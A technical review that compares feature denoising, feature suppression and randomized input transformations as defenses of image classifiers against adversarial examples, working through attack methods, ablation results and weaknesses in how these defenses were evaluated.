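# Feature denoising and feature filtering as defenses against adversarial examples, compared with randomized transformations

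## Attacks on image models and the two kinds of defense

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly to make a machine-learning model give a wrong output, while a person would notice little or no change. Researchers have studied the problem most closely in image classifiers, networks that take the pixels of a picture and return a score for each class. They usually test on two sets of labeled pictures, CIFAR-10, which has tiny pictures in ten classes, and ImageNet, which has about 1.28 million training pictures in a thousand classes.

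Adversarial training, the best-established defense, trains the network on adversarial examples. Two other kinds of defense are often combined with it. Feature-level defenses clean, suppress or reweight the activations inside the network. Transformation defenses change the image before it enters the network, for instance by shifting or resizing it, often at random, and some average over several changed copies. Lao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) report in *Test-Time Defense Against Adversarial Attacks via Stochastic Resonance of Latent Ensembles* that a method built on small shifts beats several feature-level methods under the same attacks. The strength of such evidence depends on the attack, and above all on whether the attacker knew about the defense.

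### How an attack works

The attacker has a picture x with the correct label y, a network f, and a loss L, a number that grows as the network's score for the correct class falls relative to the others. They look for a change δ that makes the loss as large as possible within a perturbation budget ε:

maximize L(f(x + δ), y) subject to |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel i

x + δ is an adversarial example if the model gives its highest score to a class other than y. The usual budget on CIFAR-10 is 8/255, or eight of the 255 brightness steps a pixel can take.

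No one can solve this maximization exactly for a deep network, so attackers climb. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made projected gradient descent (PGD) the standard way to do it. Each step moves every pixel by a small amount α in the direction that raises the loss, then pulls back any pixel that has left the allowed range:

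x_new = Π(x_old + α · sign(∇L))

Here ∇L is the gradient, the list of slopes of the loss with respect to each pixel, and Π is the pulling back.

For example, suppose three pixels have original brightness 100, 150 and 200, and the attack has a budget of 8 and a step size of 2. After some steps, the pixels are at 107, 145 and 192. If the gradient is +0.003, −0.040 and −0.0001, the loss rises when the first pixel gets brighter and the other two get darker. The attack uses only the signs of the gradient, so it moves each pixel by 2, to 109, 143 and 190. The first is now 9 above its original value and the third is 10 below, both beyond the budget, so the projection returns them to 108 and 192. The pixels end the step at 108, 143 and 192, and to a first approximation the loss has risen by 0.003 × 1 + 0.040 × 2 = 0.083. PGD-20 repeats this process 20 times. The older fast gradient sign method (FGSM)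 takes a single step of the full size ε.

### From pixels to feature maps

A change of eight brightness steps is hard to see, but a network adds up its effects across many pixels. If a unit sums 1,000 inputs, each with a weight of +0.1 or −0.1, an attacker who moves every input by 0.03 in the direction of its weight's sign shifts the sum by 1,000 × 0.1 × 0.03 = 3. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel and shift it by about 0.1. The next layer takes the shifted sums as its inputs, and because the attacker follows the gradient through all the layers, the shifts tend to reinforce one another from layer to layer.

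Liao, Liang and colleagues (2017) measured this growth in *Defense against Adversarial Attacks Using High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser*. For each layer, they divided the change in the activations by the size of the activations for the clean picture, and averaged this ratio over 30 adversarial pictures. The ratio grew through the layers of the classifier, which they call error amplification, and at the top layer it was far larger than with ordinary random noise.

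The effect is visible in feature maps, the grids of activations that each channel of a layer produces. In *Feature Denoising for Improving Adversarial Robustness*, Xie, Wu and colleagues (2018) show a picture of a digital clock that a standard 50-layer network classified as a space heater after an attack. The clean picture activated one feature map in the middle of the network mostly around the clock, while the attacked picture activated the same map all over the background. They say this noise is easy to see but hard to measure across models, because adding a denoising step and retraining changes the scale of all the features.

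A defense that cleans the input image must remove almost all of the adversarial perturbation, because the network's later layers amplify whatever remains. Cleaning the features instead targets the perturbation once it is already large, but the defense must then remove it without erasing the activations that carry the image's content.

### Training against attacks and measuring the result

Adversarial training puts the attacker's maximization inside the training objective. Ordinary training picks the weights θ that minimize the average loss on clean pictures. Adversarial training minimizes the average of the worst loss within the budget:

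minimize over θ the average of [ max over |δᵢ| ≤ ε of L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ]

In practice, the trainer runs PGD on each batch of images and updates the weights using the resulting adversarial images. This takes a lot of computation. Xie and colleagues used 30 PGD steps per update and needed about 38 hours on 128 GPUs to train one 101-layer network.

Robust accuracy is the share of test pictures that a model still classifies correctly under a stated attack and perturbation budget. For a model without randomness, the measured figure can be too high but never too low, because a better attack might succeed on pictures where the tested one failed. For example, the best network of Xie and colleagues kept 55.7% accuracy on ImageNet against 10 steps of PGD but 42.6% against 2,000 steps, with the same weights and budget.

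Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, traced such overestimates partly to PGD itself. PGD uses a fixed step size, and the gradient of its usual loss, cross-entropy, is almost zero where the network is very confident. Dividing all of one published model's scores by a constant, which changes none of its decisions, made a previously useless PGD attack effective. Croce and Hein therefore built AutoAttack, which combines four attacks with fixed settings. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, one using cross-entropy and the other a loss that is unaffected by the scale of the scores. The third, FAB, searches for the smallest change that flips the decision. The fourth, Square Attack, uses up to 5,000 queries per picture and no gradients. On more than 50 models from 35 papers, AutoAttack gave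 a lower robust accuracy than the original papers had reported in all but two cases, and for 13 models the drop exceeded ten percentage points. Croce and Hein propose it as a minimum test for new defenses and don't claim that it is the strongest possible attack.

### What the attacker knows

In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the network's architecture and weights and can compute gradients. In a black-box attack, the attacker sees only the outputs. They can query the model many times, or build adversarial examples on their own model and rely on transfer, the tendency of such examples to fool other networks too. *An Investigation of Visual Foundation Models Robustness* (Gupta and Passerone, 2025) uses a third label, gray-box, for an attacker who doesn't know the architecture but trains a substitute on the available training data.

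These labels become ambiguous once a defense is added, because an attacker may know the network but not the defense. Researchers call such an attacker oblivious. An adaptive attack, by contrast, is designed with knowledge of the defense and targets the whole defended model. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) set the usual convention for random defenses, in which a white-box attacker knows the distribution of the random choices but not the particular draw.

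Some defenses score well only because of gradient masking, which means that gradient-based attacks get no useful gradient even though adversarial examples within the budget still exist. Athalye and colleagues list warning signs, including a one-step attack that outperforms an iterative one, a black-box attack that outperforms a white-box one, and an attack with an unlimited budget that still fails on some images. They also developed or adapted the tools that most adaptive attacks now use.

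Backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA) lets an attacker estimate gradients through steps that have no usable gradient, such as rounding pixel values. The attacker runs the defense unchanged on the forward pass and replaces those steps with a smooth approximation on the backward pass. If a preprocessing step g returns an image close to its input x, the approximation can be the identity function, so the attacker computes the network's gradient at g(x) and applies it to x.

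Expectation over transformation (EOT) is a method for attacking randomized defenses. The gradient for one random shift or resize is a poor guide to the gradient for the next, so the attacker averages the gradient over many randomly drawn transformations t at every step. This average estimates the gradient of the expectation E[f(t(x))], because ∇E[f(t(x))] = E[∇f(t(x))].

### Two questions that sort the defenses

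Defenses differ in where they act and whether they use randomness, and each combination has a well-known example.

| | Fixed | Random |
|---|---|---|
| **Acts on the input** | JPEG compression | Random resizing and padding |
| **Acts on features** | Denoising blocks | Stochastic activation pruning |

JPEG compression discards fine detail in the same way every time, while random resizing and padding changes the picture's size and position on each run. Xie and colleagues' denoising blocks are filters between the layers of the network. Stochastic activation pruning, one of the defenses reviewed by Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues (2019) in *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning*, switches off a random subset of activations on each run. The attacker needs expectation over transformation (EOT) only against the randomized defenses. Most input transformations work in front of any network, while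 a feature-level defense has to go inside one and often needs to be trained with it.

The method of Lao and colleagues has elements of both kinds of defense. It shifts the picture by a few pixels in many directions, computes feature maps for each shifted copy, realigns the maps and averages them. They call it stochastic resonance, after a technique from signal processing, but "latent translation averaging" describes it better. The shifts can be random, but the version they specify uses every whole-pixel shift of up to d pixels along each axis, which gives (2d + 1)² copies, or 49 for d = 3. A good result for that version is therefore evidence that averaging over transformations helps, but it is little evidence about randomness.

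### A pixel denoiser that learns from features

The high-level representation guided denoiser of Liao and colleagues denoises images rather than features. It is a separate network, placed in front of an unchanged classifier, that takes an adversarial image x* and returns a cleaned image x̂. Features are used only during training, in the loss.

A conventional denoiser learns to minimize the pixel error ‖x̂ − x‖, the distance between the cleaned picture and the original. Liao and colleagues tried this first. On their strongest attacks against Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier, the better of their two designs at restoring pixels cut the average error from 0.0437 to 0.0164, and yet accuracy went from 14.4% to 13.8%. The remaining error grew through the layers until it was nearly as large as with no denoiser at all. So they replaced the loss with

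‖f_l(x̂) − f_l(x)‖

where f_l stands for the classifier's activations at a layer l near the top. One variant compares the last convolutional layer and another the final scores; a third drops the comparison and uses the ordinary classification loss with the true labels. The variant that compares final scores reached 69.2% on the same attacks and cost half a percentage point on clean pictures. Oddly, its output contained more pixel noise than the adversarial pictures did. The denoiser removes part of the attack and adds a counter-perturbation of its own, which is fine for the classifier and would be a failure by the standards of image restoration.

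In the table, this defense belongs with JPEG compression as a fixed defense on the input. Xie and colleagues make the same distinction between it and their own filters, which act directly on the activations. Researchers also still use denoisers with a pixel loss. *Autoencoder-Based Denoising Defense Against Adversarial Attacks on Object Detection* (Song, Kim and colleagues, 2025) puts a very small one in front of an object detector. Patterned noise had lowered the detector's main accuracy score from 0.289 to 0.164, and the denoiser raised it only to 0.170.

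A version of the guided denoiser won the defense contest at the 2017 NIPS machine-learning conference, and the organizers' report, *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (2018), describes its loss function and variants. Liao and colleagues tested the denoiser against attacks they called "white-box", but they note in a footnote that these were oblivious, meaning that the attacker computed the images on undefended classifiers, without the denoiser. When Athalye and Carlini attacked the defended model with existing techniques in *On the Robustness of the CVPR 2018 White-Box Adversarial Example Defenses* (2018), its accuracy fell to 0%. The claim in *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (2025) that the denoiser is robust to white-box attacks therefore needs correction.

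### What a fair comparison requires

Xie and colleagues report 55.7% on ImageNet, compared with 27.9% for the previous best result, which used a training method called adversarial logit pairing. They call this comparison "system-level" because the earlier result came from a different network and training setup. The most informative baseline is their own 152-layer network with the same adversarial training but no denoising blocks, which reaches 52.5%. The blocks therefore account for 3.2 of the 27.8 points between the two systems.

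So a fair comparison needs both the same network and the same training. The training is hard to match for these two kinds of defense, because Lao and colleagues apply their averaging to published weights without changing them, whereas denoising blocks are trained with the rest of the network. Even a table that lists both under the same architecture therefore compares a retrained model with an unchanged one.

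A fair comparison also requires the same budget, the same number of attack steps, and the same goal, which can be either any wrong answer or one particular wrong class. The second goal is harder to reach, as Athalye and colleagues point out, so a defense looks better against it. Xie and colleagues use such targeted attacks on ImageNet with a budget of 16 brightness levels, so their percentages aren't comparable with untargeted results on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8.

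The hardest condition for a fair comparison to meet is that attackers know equally much about each defense. Liao and colleagues' denoiser scored 69.2%, against 58.0% for an adversarially trained Inception v3, on images from an attacker who had taken account of neither defense. Lao and colleagues include an attacker who has the gradients of every shifted copy, and they report that their method still beats feature-level baselines that faced only non-adaptive attacks. This mismatch puts their method at a disadvantage, which makes its lead more impressive. Their higher, headline figures come from an attacker who ignores the averaging, and would unfairly favor the method in a comparison with any defense that had faced an adaptive attack.

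## Ablation experiments on denoising filters inside the network

Denoising blocks raised the robust accuracy of a 152-layer network on ImageNet by 3.2 points. Besides a filter, each block adds weights and computation, either of which might account for the gain. Xie and colleagues therefore ran ablations in which they removed or replaced one part of the block, retrained the whole network and repeated the attack.

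### Inside a denoising block

Partway through a convolutional network, the picture has become a stack of feature maps, so each position holds a list of numbers, one per channel. A denoising block takes this stack, x, and runs a filter over it that replaces each value with some kind of average over other positions. Call the result y. A 1×1 convolution then multiplies the list of numbers at each position by a matrix of learned weights, W, which mixes the channels and leaves the positions alone. Finally, the block adds the result to its own input:

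z = x + W·y

This addition, known as a residual connection, keeps the noise in x, but the block makes the signal larger relative to the noise, by an amount that depends on the learned weights. Suppose one channel should have an activation of 1 at some position, the attack has added 9, and the filter recovers the 1 exactly. If the filter's output has a weight of 1, the block's output is 10 + 1 = 11, of which 2 is signal and 9 is noise. With a weight of 3, the output is 10 + 3 = 13, of which 4 is signal and 9 is noise. Xie and colleagues show feature maps in which most of the scattered background activation has gone, but these maps are the filter's output before the addition.

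### The filters

Write i for the position that the filter is cleaning and j for the positions it draws on. Non-local means, a method from photo restoration, draws on every position in the map:

yᵢ = (1 / C(x)) · Σⱼ f(xᵢ, xⱼ) · xⱼ

The function f gives position j a weight that depends on the features at i and j, and C(x) is a normalizing factor. Xie and colleagues tried two versions:

Gaussian: f(xᵢ, xⱼ) = exp(θ(xᵢ)ᵀφ(xⱼ) / √d), with C(x) = Σⱼ f(xᵢ, xⱼ)

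Dot product: f(xᵢ, xⱼ) = xᵢᵀxⱼ, with C(x) = N

Here θ and φ are learned 1×1 convolutions, d is the number of channels and N is the number of positions. The Gaussian version is the same computation as self-attention, the core operation of transformer networks. For example, if a map has three positions with values 1.0, 1.4 and 6.0 in one channel, and their exponents are 2, 2 and 0, the weights are about 0.47, 0.47 and 0.06. The filtered value is then about 1.5, compared with 2.8 for a plain average. The dot-product version has no learned weights inside the filter, and its weights don't add up to 1, so it is only loosely an average.

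The bilateral filter uses the same formula but sums only over a small neighborhood Ω(i), here the 3×3 patch around position i. The mean filter drops the similarity weights as well, and the median filter takes the middle value of the patch, separately in each channel:

Mean: yᵢ = (1/9) · Σⱼ xⱼ, for j in Ω(i)

Median: yᵢ = median of the xⱼ, for j in Ω(i)

In a 3×3 patch with the rows (1.0, 1.1, 0.9), (1.0, 10.0, 1.0) and (0.9, 1.1, 1.0), the nine values add up to 18, so the mean filter replaces the spike in the center with 2.0. This is still twice the average of its neighbors, and the spike also raises their filtered values, because their own patches contain it. The median filter sorts the nine values and takes the fifth, which is 1.0, so it removes the spike. It would also remove a real detail one position wide, which is one reason to add the original features back afterwards. Neither filter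 helps if the attacker raises all nine values by 0.5, because the mean and the median both rise by 0.5.

### How much the blocks add on ImageNet

Xie and colleagues added four denoising blocks to a ResNet-152, one at the end of each stage. They trained the network only on adversarial images, made using PGD toward a random wrong class with a perturbation limit of 16 out of 256 brightness levels. They tested it by attacking all 50,000 validation images, again toward random target classes, and counted an image as correct only if the network's top prediction was the true class. An attacker can compute gradients through the denoising filters, so ordinary PGD can target the whole defended network without a substitute for the filters on the backward pass.

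| Network | 10 steps | 100 steps | 2,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3, adversarial logit pairing | 27.9% | not tested | not tested |
| ResNet-101, adversarial training | 49.7% | 38.7% | 35.8% |
| ResNet-152, adversarial training | 52.5% | 41.7% | 39.2% |
| ResNet-152 with four denoising blocks | 55.7% | 45.5% | 42.6% |

The blocks add 3.2 points at 10 attack steps, 3.8 at 100 and 3.4 at 2,000. If they only slowed the attack, the gap should close as the attacker takes more steps, but it doesn't. The gain is close to the 2.8 to 3.4 points from deepening the same network from 101 to 152 layers.

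The gain from the denoising filters is small compared with the 27.8-point improvement over the earlier record. A ResNet-101 with no filter accounts for 21.8 of those points, though the table doesn't separate the effects of architecture and training. Xie and colleagues attribute their strong results partly to a successful implementation of adversarial training, and note that other researchers had already disputed the robustness of the earlier method.

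### Taking the block apart

The most useful control is a "null" block that has the 1×1 convolution and the residual connection but no filter. It has exactly as many weights as the blocks with a mean filter, a median filter or either of the dot-product filters, and it did worse than all of them under attack. Xie and colleagues also tried adding capacity with four standard residual blocks, which turns the ResNet-152 into a ResNet-164. This helped, but every kind of denoising block helped more. The Gaussian non-local filter performed best, marginally ahead of its dot-product version.

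These comparisons rule out the number of weights as the main explanation. They don't fully establish that the filters work by removing noise, because a non-local filter also lets distant parts of the image influence each other in a single step, which the null block can't do. The 3×3 filters are better evidence for noise removal because they combine only neighboring positions and still outperform the null block.

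Removing the other parts of the block did more damage than removing the filter. Without the 1×1 convolution, accuracy fell from 55.7% to 52.1% at 10 steps and from 45.5% to 36.8% at 100. The plain ResNet-152 scores 41.7% at 100 steps, so adding the block without its convolution was worse than adding no block. Based on the arithmetic above, this is probably because without W, the network has to add the filtered features at full strength in every channel, even where filtering doesn't help. Without the residual connection, the loss never went down during training. Xie and colleagues conclude that denoising isn't sufficient by itself, since a filter that suppresses noise may suppress signal too.

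### Clean pictures

When Xie and colleagues trained the same designs on clean images, the blocks made almost no difference to accuracy. The plain ResNet-152 reached 78.91%, and two repeat runs were within 0.05 points of that. The best denoising block raised accuracy by 0.17 points and the null block by 0.15, while the median filter lowered it by 0.12. They think this suggests that the blocks are especially suited to adversarial noise, which clean images don't produce.

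The clean-image results after adversarial training complicate this interpretation. Adversarial training lowered accuracy on clean images to 62.32% for the plain network, but only to 65.30% for the network with denoising blocks. This 3.0-point gain is almost as large as the 3.2-point gain under attack, even though clean images contain no adversarial noise. Much of the benefit may therefore come from the blocks helping the network cope with a very hard training task, which makes it more accurate on all images.

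Dividing accuracy under attack by accuracy on clean pictures roughly separates added resistance to attack from a general improvement in accuracy. After 10 attack steps, the network with blocks keeps 85.3% of its clean accuracy and the plain one keeps 84.2%. After 2,000 steps, the figures are 65.2% and 62.9%. By this measure, the blocks increase resistance to attack by only one or two percentage points.

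Measuring the noise in the features directly would be more conclusive, but the scale of that noise changes each time the network is retrained. Xie and colleagues do not report results for attacks on a network with denoising blocks but no adversarial training, so their experiments do not show whether the filters offer any protection on their own.

### Independent tests with untargeted attacks

All of these white-box results come from targeted attacks, which make a defense look stronger than untargeted attacks would. The difference is especially large on ImageNet because many of its classes are similar, such as breeds of dog, and an untargeted attack can succeed by changing the prediction from one breed of terrier to another.

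Qin, Martens and colleagues (2019) ran that untargeted attack in *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*. At each step, their version of PGD raises the score of the highest-scoring wrong class and lowers the score of the correct one. They attacked the published networks at 16/255 and also trained their own versions, with and without denoising blocks, for a budget of 4/255. To limit computation, they used only the first 1,000 test images.

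| Budget | Network | Clean pictures | Untargeted attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16/255 | Published ResNet-152, no blocks | 64.1% | 6.3% |
| 16/255 | Published ResNet-152, denoising blocks | 66.8% | 7.5% |
| 4/255 | Retrained ResNet-152, no blocks | 69.2% | 39.7% |
| 4/255 | Retrained ResNet-152, denoising blocks | 69.7% | 38.9% |

The network that kept 42.6% accuracy against 2,000 steps of targeted PGD keeps 7.5% here. The advantage of the denoising blocks shrinks to 1.2 points, or 12 pictures out of 1,000, and at the smaller budget the network with blocks classifies 8 fewer pictures correctly than the one without. Differences this small could easily be due to chance. The retrained networks also use a smoother activation function than usual, so the lower budget isn't their only difference from the original design.

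The clean accuracies in this table fit the idea that the blocks mainly help with a hard training task. At 16/255, the network with blocks is 2.7 points better on clean images. At 4/255, where training is easier, it is only half a point better on clean images and no better under attack. This evidence is weak because it comes from only two pairs of networks and 1,000 images.

Qin and colleagues doubt that 16/255 is a sensible perturbation budget for ImageNet, because parts of objects from other classes seemed to lie on top of the original in the attacked pictures, so the changes were no longer imperceptible. The choice of attack matters even more at 4/255. A targeted attack made the networks predict its randomly chosen class on at most 0.5% of the pictures, while the untargeted attack brought both networks below 40% accuracy.

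*Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (Dong, Fu and colleagues, 2019) compared eight ImageNet models on 1,000 images and plotted each model's accuracy across the whole range of perturbation budgets. Under untargeted white-box attacks, the denoising network was clearly more accurate than the other seven. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the denoising blocks, because it didn't include the same network without them, and Dong and colleagues credit the result to adversarial training with PGD. They also warn that the ranking of two defenses can reverse as the budget grows, as it did for two adversarially trained networks on CIFAR-10.

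Training has remained a major source of progress on ImageNet. *A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models* (2023) tested 55 models and then set a new record for adversarial robustness by tuning adversarial training settings.

### A filter in the first layer

A network can also develop its own filters when it is trained against attacks. *Adversarial Robustness through the Lens of Convolutional Filters* (2022) compared robust networks with ordinary ones of the same architecture. The robust networks had formed thresholding filters in their early layers, which can remove perturbations before they spread.

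Suresh, Nayak and Kalyani (2025), in *First Line of Defense*, tried to get this effect through the network's design, without adversarial training. They changed only the first layer. In a ResNet-20 for CIFAR-10, they enlarged the convolution kernels (the grids of weights that slide over the image) from 3×3 to 15×15, increased the number of kernels, or filters, from 16 to 256, and added max pooling, which outputs the largest value in each 5×5 window.

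With the larger kernel, each output sums 15 × 15 × 3 = 675 pixel values instead of 27. If the weights vary smoothly across the kernel, a fine pattern of alternating increases and decreases cancels out within the window, while a gradual brightening passes through. The frequency plots of Suresh and colleagues are consistent with this. The noise left after their first layer was almost all low-frequency, whereas the ordinary first layer let strong high frequencies through. PGD produced perturbations with strong high frequencies against the ordinary network, but against the filtered network its perturbations were concentrated at very low frequencies, which the filter passes.

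Max pooling is harder to explain as a noise filter, because in the 3×3 patch from earlier it would return the spike, 10.0. It does ignore changes that don't affect the largest value in the window, and there should be fewer isolated spikes after a wide smoothing kernel. Suresh and colleagues instead hypothesize that pooling shrinks the feature map and the noise with it. But their standard design moves the window one position at a time, which hardly shrinks the map. A stride of two, which halves the map's width and height, improved accuracy under AutoAttack only from 55.23% to 56.56%. The extra filters are meant to preserve detail that pooling would otherwise lose.

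They trained all eight combinations of the three changes and attacked each with 40 steps of PGD at a budget of 1/255:

| 15×15 kernel | 256 filters | Max pooling | PGD at 1/255 | Clean pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | no | 27.2% | 91.3% |
| no | yes | no | 29.9% | 91.2% |
| no | no | yes | 45.4% | 88.4% |
| no | yes | yes | 49.9% | 89.7% |
| yes | no | no | 45.5% | 85.7% |
| yes | yes | no | 40.1% | 86.6% |
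| yes | no | yes | 51.7% | 81.0% |
| yes | yes | yes | 59.9% | 83.1% |

The kernel and the pooling each add about 18 points when used alone. More filters help with pooling but hurt with the large kernel and no pooling. The full design is the most robust but lowers accuracy on clean images by 8.2 points. Leaving out the large kernel keeps more than two thirds of the robustness gain and lowers clean accuracy by only 1.5 points, which seems like the better trade-off for many uses. None of these variants holds the number of weights constant, whereas the null block of Xie and colleagues does.

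Suresh and colleagues also measured the noise in the features. They divided the peak brightness of the input picture by the average size of the change that the attack causes in the features, so a higher value should mean less noise. After the first residual block, the value was 22.7 in the ordinary network and 89.9 in the full design. A weakness of this measure is that the peak comes from the picture, so the value depends on the scale of the features. A network whose activations are all four times smaller would score four times higher without removing any noise. The same problem kept Xie and colleagues from comparing noise levels across networks.

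### Larger budgets and ImageNet

The main tests of the first-layer filter use a budget of 1/255, an eighth of the usual one on CIFAR-10. Under AutoAttack at that budget, the ResNet-20 with the filter has 55.1% accuracy, compared with 12.4% for the ordinary version. An adversarially trained ResNet-20 from earlier work scored 36.5%, but the comparison favors the filter because that network was trained for a budget of 8/255, which greatly reduced its clean accuracy.

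In the supplement to their 2024 preprint, Suresh and colleagues test larger perturbation budgets. The filtered network's accuracy under AutoAttack falls to 27.12% at 2/255, 2.97% at 4/255 and 0.00% at 8/255. The filter helps at 2/255, where the ordinary ResNet-20 is only 0.06% accurate, but it gives no protection at 8/255, the budget used to test most other defenses. By comparison, Dong and colleagues measured 48.3% accuracy at 8/255 for a CIFAR-10 network with standard adversarial training, under an iterative attack much like PGD.

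Even some of the figures at 1/255 may be unreliable. In five of the seven main tests of the filter, the single-step attack did slightly more damage than 40 steps of PGD, which is one of Athalye and colleagues' warning signs for gradient masking. The differences are about a point or less and may come only from poorly chosen PGD settings, but they are a reason to rely on the AutoAttack figures instead.

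On ImageNet, the filter gave no robustness by itself, so Suresh and colleagues combined it with a form of adversarial training that needs little computation because it uses a single PGD step. Under AutoAttack, a ResNet-50 trained this way had 52.95% accuracy with the filter and 1.05% without it. Most of this gap is probably because single-step training failed in the network without the filter, which had resisted a single-step attack on 42.36% of the images. Qin and colleagues saw the same pattern on CIFAR-10, where networks trained with one or two PGD steps scored 0% under their strongest attack and a network trained with four steps scored 45.9%. If that explanation is right, the first layer mainly helped on ImageNet by keeping single-step training from failing. That could save a lot of computation, but it is a different benefit from filtering out noise when the network is in use.

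## Training experiments on suppressing and recalibrating features

Denoising blocks apply the same kind of filter to every channel, although some channels carry evidence for the correct class and others respond mainly to the attack. Three later methods use the class labels in the training data to distinguish them. Channel-wise Activation Suppressing (CAS) and Channel-wise Importance-based Feature Selection (CIFS) rescale whole channels. Feature Separation and Recalibration (FSR) is meant to repair unreliable individual activations instead of removing them. Each method adds a small module near the end of the network and trains it together with the network, normally on adversarial examples.

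### Channels that respond to the attack

Bai, Zeng and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Channel-wise Activation Suppressing*, averaged each of the 512 channels in the last feature layer of a ResNet-18 over all positions. In a normally trained network, adversarial images produced larger averages than clean ones. They also activated the channels more evenly, including many that clean images of the same class rarely activate. Adversarial training corrected the larger averages but only partly corrected the even activation, since roughly 150 rarely used channels still responded to adversarial images.

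*CIFS* (Yan, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) compared channels' activations with their weights in the final layer. A channel with a negative weight for a class lowers that class's score whenever it is active. In an adversarially trained network, adversarial images still activated many of these channels too strongly. The network was also much more robust on some classes than others, with 69.0% accuracy on automobiles and 16.7% on cats under PGD-20. The most active channels tended to have the largest weights for automobiles, but not for cats. Yan and colleagues concluded that a defense should suppress the channels that lower the class's score and scale the others by how much they raise it.

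### Suppressing channels by class

CAS adds an auxiliary classifier to a layer in the middle or near the end of the network. It takes the channel averages and computes a score for each class, using one weight M(c, i) for each pair of class c and channel i. The module then uses the same weights a second time, as multipliers for the channels:

new channel i = M(c, i) · old channel i

During training, c is the true label. At test time nobody knows the true label, so the module uses the class to which the auxiliary classifier gives its highest score. The training loss adds the error of the auxiliary classifiers to the error of the network's final output:

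L = CE(final output, y) + (β/S) · Σ CE(auxiliary output s, y)

CE is the cross-entropy loss, S is the number of modules and β sets how much they count.

A made-up example with four channels and two classes shows what the multipliers do. Channels 1 and 4 respond to cats, channel 3 responds to dogs, and channel 2 responds to both.

| | Channel 1 | Channel 2 | Channel 3 | Channel 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
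| Weight for cat | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Weight for dog | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| Clean picture of a cat | 3 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Same picture, weak attack | 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Weak attack, after suppression | 3.0 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Same picture, strong attack | 2 | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| Strong attack, after suppression | 0.2 | 1.0 | 4.0 | 0.0 |

Under the weak attack, the auxiliary scores are 5.0 for cat and 3.4 for dog. The module therefore uses the cat weights, which cut the false dog signal in channel 3 from 2 to 0.2. If the rest of the network uses the same weights, cat's lead grows from 1.6 to 3.1.

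Under the strong attack, the scores are 3.4 for cat and 5.2 for dog, so the module uses the dog weights. It then suppresses channel 1, the best remaining evidence for a cat, and leaves the false signal in channel 3 unchanged. This increases dog's lead over cat from 1.8 to 3.4. A wrong auxiliary prediction therefore makes the final error harder to correct than it would be without the module.

### Attacks on the auxiliary classifier

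Training makes this dependence worse because the multipliers always come from the true class, so the later layers can learn to recognize the class from the pattern of multipliers instead of from the picture. If they do, the final output at test time would mostly copy the auxiliary prediction. Bai and colleagues observe that a module near the end of the network makes predictions very similar to the final ones, but they treat this as reassuring.

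The choice of class also affects the attack. The chosen class changes abruptly when one auxiliary score overtakes another, so the gradient of the final loss doesn't show how to change it. An attacker who follows only that gradient can use only the multipliers for the class already chosen.

Yan and colleagues measured the effect on their own CAS network, which had two modules. They varied how much weight the attack gave to the auxiliary losses:

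| Target of PGD-20 | CAS | CIFS |
|---|---|---|
| Final output only | 88.45% | 52.64% |
| Final output and modules, weighted as in training | 49.76% | 51.23% |
| First module only | 45.29% | 54.96% |
| No attack | 86.73% | 83.86% |

The plain network had 46.62% accuracy under PGD-20. When an attack targeted only the final output of the network with CAS, the network was more accurate than on clean images, an extreme case of gradient masking. Bai and colleagues avoided this problem by attacking the final and auxiliary losses together. But attacking the first module alone was more effective, and reduced the CAS network's accuracy below the plain network's.

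Bai and colleagues also tried attacking only the module, and found 47.99% accuracy, compared with 46.50% for a plain network. The two groups therefore disagree about whether CAS slightly helps or slightly hurts. Their networks have different numbers of modules. Yan and colleagues searched over more attacks, but were also testing a competitor's method.

The largest improvements that Bai and colleagues report are probably not real. They appeared under the Carlini–Wagner (C&W) attack, which tries to close the gap between the score of the correct class and the highest other score. Under this attack, CAS raised accuracy from 50.90% to 67.17% on a network trained with TRADES, a variant of adversarial training that also penalizes differences between the outputs for clean and adversarial pictures. Under AutoAttack, the gain was less than one point, from 47.46% to 48.38%. Bai and colleagues attribute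 the C&W result to larger gaps between the class scores, but larger gaps can make an attack's gradients less useful without moving the nearest adversarial example farther away.

### Using more than one likely class

CIFS keeps the idea of an auxiliary classifier, here called a probe, but doesn't rely on its top prediction alone. The module adds up the k highest class scores and computes how much this sum would change if each channel became slightly more active. The resulting slope, gᵢ, is the relevance of channel i. A softmax turns the relevances into positive multipliers that add up to 1:

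mᵢ = exp(gᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(gⱼ/T)

The temperature T controls how strongly the mask favors the most relevant channels. During training, the true label replaces the probe's first choice among the k classes, and the loss again combines the final error with the probes' errors. At test time, the module uses the k classes the probe ranks highest.

For the strongly attacked cat, using only the top class would multiply channel 1 by 0.17 and channel 3 by 0.41, again favoring the false evidence. Using the top two classes multiplies both channels by 0.27, so the ratio of cat evidence to dog evidence stays the same, and the later layers still have to distinguish the two classes.

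This helps because an adversarial example usually lowers the correct class's rank only slightly. In an adversarially trained ResNet-18 under PGD-20, the correct class ranked first for 46.62% of pictures and in the top two for 71.71%. When Yan and colleagues built CIFS with only the top class, accuracy was 47.24% whether the attacker targeted only the probes or also the final output. When the probe was wrong, the final output was wrong too. With the top two classes, an attack on the probe left the probe correct on 48.72% of pictures and the final output correct on 54.96%, so the later layers corrected some of the probe's mistakes. Using three classes was slightly worse than using two under the strongest attack, probably because the third class brings in more irrelevant channels.

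Yan and colleagues used a probe to compute relevance rather than the network's final output. With the final output, the training gradient would have to pass through a second gradient, and through a third if the network had two modules. They expected this to make training unstable. However, the probe can misidentify which channels the rest of the network will use.

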